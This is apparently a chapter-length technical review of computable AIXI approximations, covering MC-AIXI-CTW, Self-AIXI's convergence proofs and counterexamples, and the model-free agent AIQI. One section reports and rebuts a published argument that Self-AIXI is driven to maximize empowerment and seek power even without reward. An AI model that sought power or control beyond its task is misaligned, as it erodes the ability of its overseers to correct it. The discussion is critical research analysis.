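One result concerns the search and another concerns the model. For the search, let V be the highest achievable value over the next m steps according to the model, and V̂ the estimate from ρUCT. For every ε > 0 and every history h, with a suitable C,

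Pr( |V(h) − V̂(h)| ≤ ε ) → 1 as the number of simulations through h goes to infinity

The chance of picking a suboptimal action also goes to zero. Veness and colleagues state this for a search that uses the true environment μ. If the search uses a different model, the same argument shows only that the estimate approaches the value in that model.

So the estimate approaches the true value only if the model also approaches μ. For any Bayesian mixture, the expected squared prediction error, added up over n steps, is at most

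the minimum over all models ρ in the class of [ ln(1/w(ρ)) + D(μ‖ρ) ]

Here w(ρ) is the starting weight of ρ, and D(μ‖ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that μ and ρ give to the n percepts. If D grows more slowly than n for some model in the class, the average error per step goes to zero. Veness and colleagues also prove a bound on values when suffix trees within the depth limit can express μ exactly. If a fixed policy is followed for b steps, the expected average squared difference between its value in the mixture and its true value shrinks in proportion to (log b)/b.

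Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the optimum if the environment has fixed rules, depends only on the last n steps and always allows the agent to recover from mistakes. They concede that the argument "isn't completely rigorous", because the theorem they rely on covers a countable set of models and theirs is uncountable. The argument also assumes an agent that plans to the end of its life, whereas the real program plans a few steps ahead and needs occasional random actions to explore enough.

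If no model in the class fits, the agent can become certain of the wrong values. In a variant of the earlier example, the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best policy alternates between left and right and earns 1 at every step. But a tree of depth 1 uses only the current action. If the agent acts at random while it learns, half of its left moves and half of its right moves earn a reward, so every estimate settles at 0.5, as does the predicted reward per step of any plan. More data and simulations only bring these values closer to 0.5. The error bound allows this because the best model's divergence from μ grows by ln 2, or about 0.69, at every step. A tree of depth 3 solves the problem because the third most recent bit is the previous action.

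### The original experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of Pacman, using a workstation with eight processor cores. They first let it explore, then switched exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. They also replaced the tree search with a simpler method that tries each possible first action and then chooses later actions at random.

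| Problem | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Reward with tree search | Reward with the simpler search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
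| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These amounts of experience and search were enough for optimal or nearly optimal play. Search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where a tiger is behind one door and gold is behind another. The agent can hear the tiger only while sitting but must stand up to open a door, so it has to plan several steps ahead. On the other problems, having a good model mattered more than planning. Learning the model could take a lot of experience, such as five million steps for Kuhn poker, a game with three cards.

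The comparison agents were U-Tree, which splits its history into states when their estimated values differ, and Active-LZ, which predicts using Lempel-Ziv compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on all eight problems. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not run tic-tac-toe, because it lists every possible percept at each step. U-Tree became too slow for long runs. However, no public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own.

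The Pacman game has about 10⁶⁰ states, and the agent could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its scores rose with more experience and with more simulations. Researchers still use the agent as a baseline, and Kim and Lee compared a version of AIQI with it in 2026. But Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound, which short suffix trees predict badly.

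### Larger classes

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) enlarges the class by having the trees branch on the answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history, instead of on the latest bits. The formula for W still works because each node still has two branches. A prediction can depend on something that happened a thousand steps ago, as long as one of the questions is about it.

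Someone then has to supply the right questions. Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested their agent on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. The agent could vaccinate or quarantine groups of them, and it lost reward for each positive test and each intervention. A filter selected, from 1,489 candidate questions, those that helped to predict rewards. With this filter the agent learned to end the epidemic early, but when random forests, a standard alternative, selected the questions, its performance did not improve. Even the successful agent systematically vaccinated people more than twice, although the extra vaccinations had no effect in the simulation. The candidate questions did not contain enough information to isolate this effect.

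In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023), a human operator can add models while the agent is running. A new model has no past predictions on which to base its weight, so the agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, treats it as if it had predicted past rewards exactly as well as the agent's own mixture. In the simplest setting, where the weights follow Bayes' rule, a model added with a prior weight of 0.1 gets a share of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, however long the agent has been running. If it then gives each reward twice the probability that the old models do, it outweighs them after four steps. The agent can also drop old models to make room for new ones.

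However, DynamicHedgeAIXI simplifies the planning. It scores an action by averaging its models' Q-values, each calculated as if the agent will follow that model's own policy afterwards. In the earlier two-step example, with the best policy for each environment, this rule gives both first actions a score of 1.15, so the agent would miss the advantage of trying action *a* first. The guarantee is also relative to the best models available to the agent, so the original problem remains if the operator never supplies a good one.

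### Neural networks trained to imitate universal prediction

One can train a neural network on the output of random programs instead of writing down a class of models. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) fed random bits to a universal Turing machine as programs and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. The probability of drawing a program p of length |p| is 2^(−|p|), as in AIXI's prior. Because the network receives only the output and not the program, the predictions with the lowest average loss are those of the Bayesian mixture over all the programs.

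To make this computable, Grau-Moya and colleagues limited the length of the programs, their running time and the length of their output. They prove that the data approach Solomonoff's ideal as the limits and the number of samples grow. The network approaches it too if it is large enough to represent the mixture and training finds the right parameters, but they call both assumptions unrealistic. They also prove that the programs can be drawn from any computable distribution, not just fair coin flips, if it gives every finite program a positive probability and that probability goes to zero as programs get longer. The result is then the universal prior of some other Turing machine. Choosing a better distribution helps in practice because most random programs are uninteresting, and one such distribution produced 137 times as many interesting ones.

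CTW is an exact benchmark for such networks. When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained them on data from random suffix trees, large Transformers (the design behind today's language models) and large LSTMs (an older design) matched CTW on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences four times as long, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the Transformers failed, while CTW has no such limit. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues review this work in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) and conclude that a large gap remains between networks and universal prediction.

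The training data take over the role of the model class. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, found that small Transformers can do well on several kinds of data but generally transfer poorly to kinds they were not trained on. Very large networks transfer better. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, the language model Chinchilla 70B, trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size, compared with 61.7% for the PNG format. (This does not count the size of the model itself.)

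*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much a small training error can matter. Let η be the amount by which a network's expected loss on a whole sequence exceeds that of the ideal mixture. The extra squared prediction error is at most 0.7η when averaged over environments according to their starting weights, but in a single environment of weight w it can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor.

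Their proof uses a history that is very rare in training, such as one with probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million. If η is 0.01 bits, a network can replace the next 10,485 predictions after this history with coin flips and remain within its error allowance. In an environment that always produces this history, the network would make all of these predictions at random, even though its average loss is almost perfect. Li and Teng's remedy is to add more examples of important but rare environments to the training data. If a family of environments makes up 1% of the data, η/w becomes η/0.01, which is 1 in this example instead of about 10,000.

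No computable predictor can succeed everywhere, because an environment can run the predictor's code and then do something other than what it predicts, as in the proof that AIXI is incomputable. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's stronger 2018 finding that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. Li and Teng's bounds are compatible with this, but for a real network η can stay small only up to some finite sequence length.

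*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes the interpretation of the experiments, arguing that good compression does not show that a network weights programs by 2^(−|p|), because a network can also compress well by exploiting statistical regularities. The objection is fair for evidence from compression alone. The comparison with CTW is stronger evidence because the correct Bayesian predictions are known in that case, but it covers only suffix trees.

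Even a perfect predictor would not yet be an agent. Suppose a network is trained on recordings of an expert who knows where the tiger is. In the recordings, the expert's choice of the left door is good evidence that the gold is there. If the network then samples an action from its own predictions and picks the left door, it may treat its own choice as evidence that the gold is there too. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* calls such errors causal delusions and suggests letting the network observe the consequences of its own actions during training. MC-AIXI-CTW avoids the problem because its trees take actions as given and learn only from the percepts that follow.

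### Where more computation helps

MC-AIXI-CTW can use extra computation to run more simulations, which is what an agent needs in a problem like Extended Tiger. Its designers can also use it for a larger model class. Computation time grows only linearly with the depth of the context trees, although deeper trees may need far more experience to fill their leaves, and a larger network can imitate more programs if its training data include them. But more simulations cannot make up for a model missing from the class. If the epidemic agent had run a thousand times as many, it would have estimated the value of a third vaccination under its model more precisely, but the model would still have been wrong.

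## Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own choices

An agent that plans by search must mostly start over after every percept. MC-AIXI-CTW may run thousands of simulations to find a good move, but its context trees record only how the environment behaved, not the results of the search. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that stores its conclusions and does almost no planning.

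The idea comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which train a neural network to predict the moves their own search selects and then use the network to guide later searches. Catt and colleagues point out that this works well in practice but has little theory behind it. Self-AIXI takes the method to its extreme. The agent compares only the actions available now and uses a learned model of its own behavior to predict all the later ones.

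### How Self-AIXI chooses an action

Self-AIXI has the same mixture environment ξ as AIXI. It also has a mixture ζ (the Greek letter zeta) over a class of candidate policies, each with a weight ω(π) that expresses the agent's belief that π is the policy it follows:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h), summed over all candidate policies π

After each action, the agent revises these weights by Bayes' rule, just as it revises its beliefs about the environment after each percept. So ζ is a prediction of the agent's next action, learned from its past actions. Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest Q-value of ζ in ξ:

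aₜ = arg max over a of Q(ζ, ξ; h, a)

This is the value of taking a now and afterwards doing whatever ζ predicts. AIXI would instead assume the best possible action at every later step, and finding those actions is what makes its search so large. Estimating the value of a given policy takes no search. A program can draw actions from ζ and percepts from ξ up to the effective horizon and average the returns. Because returns lie between 0 and 1, 2,500 samples give a standard error of at most 0.01, however many actions there are. (The two mixtures are still incomputable if they cover all programs, so Self-AIXI saves on planning but not on prediction.)

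Suppose an agent plays a game in rounds of two steps and already knows the rules. If it starts with the safe action, it gets a reward of 0.3 at the second step whatever it does. If it starts down a path instead, it comes to a fork, where turning right gives a reward of 1 and turning left gives nothing. We can ignore later rounds when comparing the two first actions, because each round starts afresh.

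At first, ζ gives each turn a probability of 0.5. The agent therefore estimates the path's value at 0.5, which is more than 0.3, and sets out. At the fork, it estimates that turning right is worth 1 and turning left is worth 0, so it turns right. This turn is added to the data for ζ. With the estimator from context tree weighting, the predicted probability of a right turn rises to 0.75 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.95 after nine, and the estimated value of the path rises with it.

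The agent made an easy choice at the fork, and its self-model learned to predict that choice, so the agent could account for it at the start of the round without searching two steps ahead for the best plan. On a longer path, each choice the agent learns to expect of itself makes the choice before it look better. In general, Self-AIXI's action is at least as good as following ζ, according to ξ, because the best action cannot be worse than the average over ζ's predictions. The self-model then learns this slightly better behavior, and the next choice improves on that.

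Catt and colleagues suggest that large sequence models could serve as both ζ and ξ, since Self-AIXI's computation is almost entirely prediction. But they acknowledge that the guarantees would no longer apply if a black-box predictor replaced the Bayesian self-model.

### From good steps to a good policy

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. Their proof assumes that the agent's own policy, πS, is among the candidates in ζ. This assumption is demanding because that candidate has to describe an agent that consults the whole mixture.

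Given the assumption, ζ learns to predict the agent. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that ζ and πS assign to any set of possible futures in ξ. The expected value of D goes to zero on histories that the agent produces. The argument is the same one that shows a Bayesian mixture over environments learns to predict the true environment, with policies in place of environments.

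Next, the advantage of choosing one action freely has to disappear. If the agent chooses one action and then leaves the rest to ζ, its advantage over following ζ from the start is

β = max over a of Q(ζ, ξ; h, a) − V(ζ, ξ; h)

which is at most D. For instance, if ζ gives the agent's next action a probability of 0.99, β is at most 0.01. Once ζ predicts the agent well, there is almost nothing left to gain from changing a single action.

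However, several changes together could still gain a lot. Let Δ(h) be the full gap between the optimal value and the value of ζ, both in ξ. Then

Δ(h) ≤ β + γ · (the largest average Δ at the next step, over all actions)

The inequality refers to the gap at the next step after *any* action, including actions the agent never takes, and ζ may predict badly after those. We therefore can't conclude from the inequality alone that Δ vanishes along with β. That would follow if the gap at the next step were the same as the gap now, because then Δ ≤ β/(1 − γ).

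Catt and colleagues therefore add a condition. They call a policy "sensible off-policy" if, from some time onwards and in expectation over its own histories, the largest average gap after any action is at most 1 + α times the gap after the action the policy takes, where γ(1 + α) must be less than 1. (The theorem imposes this on the agent's policy, but the proof needs it for the gap of ζ.) It follows that the expected gap is at most

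β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 10β for α = 0 and 100β for α = 0.1, and there is no bound once α reaches 1/9. With γ = 0.99, α has to stay below about 0.01. The more far-sighted the agent is, the less its self-model's accuracy can drop away from the agent's usual path.

### The three theorems

Catt and colleagues prove three convergence results. In each, the true environment μ is in the class that ξ covers.

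| What converges | On which histories | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The expected gap between the optimal value in ξ and Self-AIXI's value in ξ goes to zero | Those that Self-AIXI produces in μ | ζ includes the agent's policy, and the policy is sensible off-policy |
| The expected difference between AIXI's value in μ and Self-AIXI's value in μ goes to zero | Those that Self-AIXI produces in μ | As above, and ξ also learns to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over |
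| Self-AIXI's value in μ approaches the optimal value | Those that some policy π produces in μ | ζ's class includes π and a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … whose values approach the optimum in every environment of the class; after every history, ζ's value in ξ is at most εₜ below that of πₜ, where εₜ goes to zero |

In the first result, Self-AIXI matches AIXI by the standard of the agent's own beliefs. The proof bounds the gap between them on average over environments, weighted by their starting weights. It then multiplies this bound by 1/w(μ), where w(μ) is the true environment's starting weight, to get a bound for that environment. If the starting weight is 2^(−20), the factor is about a million. The gap still converges to zero, but it may take very long to get close. Catt and colleagues also express this result as convergence to the maximum Legg-Hutter intelligence. Their score uses the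 weights the agent has after a long history, whereas the original measure scores an agent from its first step.

The second result concerns actual rewards, so it needs an extra condition. Two actions can have nearly equal values under ξ but very different values under μ. If AIXI would take one and Self-AIXI always takes the other, Self-AIXI may never observe the difference. The extra condition rules this out by assuming that ξ becomes accurate about AIXI's behavior on histories AIXI did not produce.

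The third is the self-optimizing property, which AIXI has whenever any policy has it. Self-AIXI also needs its self-model to be already almost as good as the policies πₜ after every history. Catt and colleagues concede that they know of no interesting pair of classes for which this and the other assumptions hold. They add that with geometric discounting there may be no widely recognized classes of environments in which any policy is self-optimizing. In their abstract, they report that Self-AIXI inherits the property but omit these qualifications.

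### An agent that underestimates itself

The game with the fork shows how the off-policy condition can fail. Suppose that, before the agent knew which turn gave the reward, it came to the fork four times and turned left each time. The estimator then gives a right turn a probability of ½/5 = 0.1. Once the agent has learned the rules, it values the path at 0.1, so it takes the safe action for a reward of 0.3.

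This estimate never improves, because the agent never reaches the fork and ζ gets no data about which way it would turn. If someone placed the agent there, it would turn right immediately, since it knows that turning right gives a reward of 1. ζ learns to predict the safe action very accurately, and β goes to zero as the proof requires, but the agent receives 0.3 per round forever instead of 1. With a starting probability of 0.5 it learned to take the path, and any value above 0.3 would have been enough.

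This failure differs from AIXI's failure to explore an unknown reward in the earlier example, because this agent knows its environment perfectly and is wrong only about itself. AIXI would take the path here, since it chooses the second action as part of its plan.

The off-policy condition rules out cases like this one. With γ = 0.9 and a self-model that expects the safe action in all later rounds, the gap Δ is about 0.30 after the safe action and 0.39 after setting out on the path. The ratio is 1.30, but the condition requires it to be below 1.11.

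Even near-certainty about its own policy may not help the agent. The original definition of Self-AIXI includes a formula that weights the candidate policies without accounting for the action being considered. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* corrects this formula. With the correct weights, a policy that always starts with the safe action contributes nothing to the estimate for the path, because taking the path would contradict that policy. The agent's actual policy always starts with the safe action, so the estimate comes entirely from other candidates, which may turn left at the fork.

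Wyeth (2025), in the online essay *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, makes the same point with a swimmer who wants to reach another island. The swimmer could easily swim there, but could also choose to sink after jumping in. An agent unsure which it would do may stay on the shore and never find out. Wyeth objects that the off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", because it assumes the agent already knows it would swim. He also objects that Catt and colleagues give no example of a policy class that contains their agent.

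*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* has since supplied such classes, which answers the second objection. The first is harder to answer. The condition limits only how much larger the gap may be after untried actions, so it is not the same as the conclusion. But nothing else in the proof constrains the agent's beliefs about those actions, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* notes that nobody has shown the condition to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

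Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture for the class of all programs, using an environment with two actions, up and down. An agent that always goes up gets a reward of R at every step. If it switches to down, it gets nothing at first and then 1 at every later step, as long as it keeps going down. Going up right after the first down gives no reward.

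With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.85, switching permanently to down is worth 0.9, so AIXI switches. But suppose Self-AIXI expects to go back up after one step down. It would then get no reward for two steps, and even a reward of 1 at every later step would be worth only 0.9² = 0.81. So it keeps going up and never learns that it would have continued down.

The proof constructs a universal Turing machine for which ζ has this expectation. The machine gives very short programs to the policy that always goes up. A single step down would rule out that policy, so the machine also favors policies that return to going up after a step down. Nearly all of the environment weight is on the true environment, and with a suitable oracle the self-model includes the agent's own policy. Those assumptions therefore don't guarantee that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI.

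Planning any fixed number of steps k before relying on the self-model does not solve the problem either, because the same construction works with a longer delay before the reward of 1. For k = 10 and γ = 0.9, the agent can settle for about a third of the reward it could eventually have had. The machine is specially built, as in the hardness results for AIXI. Self-AIXI may still converge under more natural starting weights, but nobody has proved that it does.

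Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with a clearer one. He argued that an agent should be nearly optimal if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that it will go on choosing as it does now, in the true environment. He has since marked the proof as broken because the agent's estimates for actions it doesn't take can be too low, which is also what goes wrong at the fork.

Planning all its later actions, as AIXI does, would make the agent trust itself even when it shouldn't. Wyeth discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear accident, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. Kim and Lee's remedy, occasional random actions, keeps the self-model and makes the off-policy condition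 unnecessary.

### Experiments with a self-model

Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction by changing one part of MC-AIXI-CTW. The new version, MC-Self-AIXI, replaces the random actions at the end of each simulation with actions drawn from a second context-tree model that predicts the agent's own choices.

This should matter most when a reward is several moves away. If reaching the reward takes five correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time, random play succeeds about once in a thousand simulations. Once the agent has begun to find the reward, a simulation that follows the agent's own habits succeeds far more often.

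Each agent played each of five problems once, for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per action. Both took random actions with a probability that started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.999 at every step, or about 200 random actions per run. The scores are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps. The right-hand column gives the scores that Veness and colleagues reached with the original agent, often with more experience or more simulations.

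| Problem | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI | Original experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 | Apparently on a different scale |

The self-model helped a great deal in the first three problems, and Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two. But each agent was run only once on each problem, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to chance. The baseline's score in the cheese maze is especially puzzling because the same agent did far better in the original experiments, with the same number of simulations and a quarter of the experience. This suggests that something other than the missing self-model held the baseline back.

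The experiments also do not test the theorems. MC-Self-AIXI still runs a tree search before every action, whereas the theoretical agent has only its self-model to look beyond the next step. MC-Self-AIXI also takes random actions, which occasionally lead it to places like the fork, where it can discover what it would do. The results therefore support the claim that a self-model makes search more efficient better than they support the claim that it can replace search.

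### Does Self-AIXI seek control?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that Self-AIXI has a built-in drive for control. Empowerment measures how strongly an agent's actions determine what happens to it, and variational empowerment is an estimate of it that is never too high. They add a term to Self-AIXI's objective that penalizes differences between ζ and the optimal policy. They show that variational empowerment equals true empowerment minus a penalty of this kind, which vanishes as ζ approaches the optimal policy. They conclude that the agent maximizes empowerment and would seek power even where power brings no extra reward.

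The conclusion doesn't follow. The original Self-AIXI has no such penalty, and an agent could calculate it only if it already knew the optimal policy. Hayashi and Takahashi also rely on the 2023 convergence theorem, with its unproved condition, and report no experiments. More importantly, removing the penalty makes the estimate of empowerment exact but does not increase empowerment itself. Suppose an agent can enter a room with no exit, where it gets a reward of 1 forever whatever it does, or stay outside with many options and a reward of 0.9. The optimal policy is to enter the room. A self-model that predicts this choice perfectly brings the penalty to zero, although the agent gives up all its control by entering.

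## AIQI, which learns its own values without a world model

AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, predicts the value of an action directly, whereas Self-AIXI needs models of its environment and itself to work that value out. Kim and Lee presented AIQI at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026.

A model-based agent learns how its environment responds and uses that knowledge to evaluate actions, while a model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, but AIXI and all earlier agents with comparable guarantees are model-based. Whether a model-free agent could match them was an open problem. The closest predecessor to AIQI is Compress and Control, a 2015 algorithm that also predicts returns, but its analysis covers only environments in which the agent can observe everything relevant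 to its next decision. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is near-optimal without this restriction.

### What AIQI predicts

AIQI learns from the returns it has received. The H-step return of a step is

(1 − γ) · (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_H)

where r₁ is the reward of that step and the others are the rewards of the next H − 1 steps. AIQI rounds the return down to a multiple of 1/M, so there are only M possible values. With γ = 0.9, H = 3 and M = 100, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 0.1 · (1 + 0 + 0.81) = 0.181, which AIQI records as 0.18.

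AIQI starts with a class of return-predictors. Each gives the probability of every rounded return after a history and an action. AIQI averages their predictions, weighted by its current belief in each predictor, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does with environments. This average is called ψ.

AIQI has to deal with delayed returns, a difficulty that AIXI and Self-AIXI don't have. A percept comes right after the action, but a return is complete only after all H rewards have arrived. If AIQI wrote each return into its history next to its action, the latest H − 1 returns would always be missing. Kim and Lee therefore insert a return only at every Nth step, counting back from the present, where N is at least H.

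With H = 3 and N = 4, for example, an agent at step 9 inserts the returns of steps 5 and 1. The return of step 5 depends on the rewards of steps 5 to 7, all of which the agent has already received. At step 10, the agent inserts the returns of steps 6 and 2. There are N such patterns, and AIQI keeps a separate mixture of return-predictors for each.

At each step, the agent does the following:

1. For each action a, calculate the probability ψ(z | h, a) of every rounded return z, using the mixture that belongs to this step.
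2. Average the returns to get an estimated Q-value, Q̂(h, a) = Σ z · ψ(z | h, a).
3. With probability 1 − τ, take the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise, pick one of the actions at random, all with equal probability.
4. Receive the percept and add it to the history.
5. Calculate the return that the new reward completes, and use it to revise the weights.

If ψ assigns probability 0.25 to a return of 0.8 and probability 0.75 to a return of 0.2, the estimate is 0.35. AIQI does not run a tree search or simulate futures. Later events affect the estimate only because past returns include them, and those returns depended on the agent's own later actions. Q̂ therefore estimates the value of taking an action now and then behaving as usual.

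In the game with the fork, an AIQI agent that turns left and right equally often will learn that setting out on the path returns 0.5 on average. It will also learn that right turns are rewarded and left turns are not, so it will start to turn right more often. The average return from the path then rises towards 1, and so does the agent's prediction for the path.

AIQI is "model-free" only in a limited sense, because a broad class of return-predictors can include programs that simulate the whole environment. For some environments, simulation may be the shortest way to predict a return. But AIQI never uses such a program to predict the next observation, and it evaluates the program only by its predictions of returns. Kim and Lee therefore claim only that near-optimal behavior does not require an *explicit* world model.

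### From accurate predictions to a near-optimal policy

The main theorem is that AIQI, with suitable parameters, is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. This means that, with probability 1, its value in the true environment μ eventually comes within ε of the best possible value and stays there.

The theorem assumes a grain of truth, meaning that each class of return-predictors contains the one that is correct for AIQI's own behavior in μ. This requirement is circular, because AIQI's behavior depends on the whole class. Kim and Lee show that suitable classes exist if the predictors can use a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that use the same device.

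The proof first shows that AIQI's predictions become accurate on its own histories. If the correct return-predictor starts with weight w, then ψ gives every sequence of returns at least w times its true probability. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that ψ and the correct predictor assign to any set of possible futures goes to zero.

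This says little about futures that AIQI is unlikely to produce, and a comparison with the best policy may involve exactly those. Random actions close the gap. If there are |A| actions, AIQI takes each of them with a probability of at least τ/|A| at every step, so it follows any given plan of k actions with a probability of at least (τ/|A|)^k. A large prediction error at the end of such a plan, multiplied by this probability, would show up in the overall difference. The average error after the plan is therefore at most

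2d · (|A|/τ)^k

With two actions and τ = 0.001, each further step of the plan multiplies the bound by 2,000.

This part of the proof also explains why N should be larger than H. To bound predictions several steps ahead, the returns used for those predictions must already be complete. In the example with N = 4, the mixture for step 10 uses the returns of steps 6 and 2, which the agent already knows at step 9. With N = 3, it would use the return of step 7, which is still incomplete at step 9 because it includes that step's reward. Although the agent itself never looks further ahead, each step added to N extends the proof's bound to predictions one step further ahead.

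Next, accurate predictions lead to good single choices. Rounding changes a return by less than 1/M, and ignoring all rewards after H steps changes it by at most γ^H. If every estimated Q-value is within some amount e of the true one, the action that AIQI prefers is at most 2e worse than the best, since AIQI may overrate the first by e and underrate the second by e. Random actions cost at most another 2τ. These amounts bound the one-step gap, which is

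g(h) = max over a of Q(π, μ; h, a) − V(π, μ; h)

where π is AIQI's policy. It measures how much the agent could gain by changing its current action and nothing else.

A small one-step gap does not yet make a good policy, as the agent at the fork showed. Let G(h) = Vmax(μ; h) − V(π, μ; h) be the whole gap, and let a′ be the action after which the best policy would outdo AIQI by the most. Taking a′ gives both policies the same expected reward now, so the difference between them after a′ must come from later steps. It follows that

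G(h) ≤ g(h) + γ · (the average G at the next step, after a′)

Catt and colleagues reached nearly the same inequality for Self-AIXI. They applied it once, and then needed the off-policy condition to relate the gap at the next step to the gap now. Kim and Lee apply it to the gap at the next step as well, then to the gap after that, and so on for L steps:

G(now) ≤ g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + … + γ^(L−1) · g_(L−1) + γ^L

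Here g_k is the average one-step gap after k steps of always taking a′, and L = N − H + 1. The last term accounts for the gap that remains after L steps, which is at most 1 before discounting and at most γ^L after. The bound now contains only one-step gaps, and the random actions keep those small even on a path that AIQI hardly ever takes. If γ is 0.9 and every one-step gap is 0.006, their discounted sum is less than 0.06 however long the chain is. After 39 steps the last term is 0.016.

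The result requires a randomized policy. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can be strongly asymptotically ε-optimal in general environments if ε is below 1/4.

The result extends to several interacting AIQI agents, because each can treat the others as part of its environment. If the assumptions hold for all of them, eventually no agent could gain more than ε by switching to another policy, a condition called an ε-Nash equilibrium. The proof also works for other kinds of discounting whose weights shrink at least as fast as some geometric sequence. It does not cover the 1/t² weights described earlier, because the effective horizon then grows with the agent's age and no fixed H remains long enough. Kim and Lee leave an extension to semimeasures, which AIXI's class includes, for future work.

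### The size of the parameters

Kim and Lee divide the allowed loss ε into five equal parts, one for each source of error. With ε = 0.1, each part is 0.02.

| Source of the loss | Requirement | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at random | τ at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | τ at most 0.001 |
| Rounding the returns | M at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | M at least 1,000 |
| Ignoring rewards after H steps | γ^H at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | H = 66 |
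| Ending the chain after L steps | N at least H + log(ε/5)/log(γ) | N at least 104 |
| Wrong predictions | d below a bound that depends on all the others | d about 10⁻¹²⁹ with two actions |

Designers can choose the first four. The last has to come from experience, and the proof sets it to

d = ετ / (20 · |A| · (1 + x + x² + … + x^(L−1))), where x = γ|A|/τ

With two actions x is 1,800, and N = 104 gives L = 39, so the sum in the denominator is about 5 × 10¹²³. An agent that estimates an unknown frequency typically needs a hundred times as many observations to cut its error tenfold. At that rate, an error of 10⁻¹²⁹ would take about 10²⁵⁸ observations. Even with ε = 0.5, which is half the range of values, the required d is about 10⁻⁶⁰. The theorem therefore guarantees what happens in the limit but gives no usable rate of convergence, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives no rate either.

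The requirement may often be much weaker in practice. The calculation assumes that AIQI would take each of the 39 actions in the better plan only by chance. If the plan differed from AIQI's usual behavior at just two steps, AIQI would follow it about once in four million attempts, compared with once in 10¹²⁹. But the proof has to cover the worst case, and it includes no separate guarantee for easier cases.

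The long period N slows learning in another way. Each of the 104 mixtures learns from only one return in every 104 steps, or about 960 in 100,000 steps, and the mixtures don't share what they learn. An agent that models its environment can learn from every percept.

The parameters are also fixed in advance, so AIQI does not keep getting closer to the optimum forever. An agent with τ = 0.001 takes a random action about once every thousand steps for as long as it runs, which is dangerous where a single action can do permanent damage.

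### Repairing the proof for Self-AIXI

The chain of inequalities does not depend on how the agent obtains its Q-values, so it also applies to Self-AIXI. Kim and Lee modify Self-AIXI only in how it chooses actions. With probability 1 − τ, it still takes the action with the highest Q(ζ, ξ; h, a), and otherwise it picks an action at random. They call this agent ε-greedy Self-AIXI.

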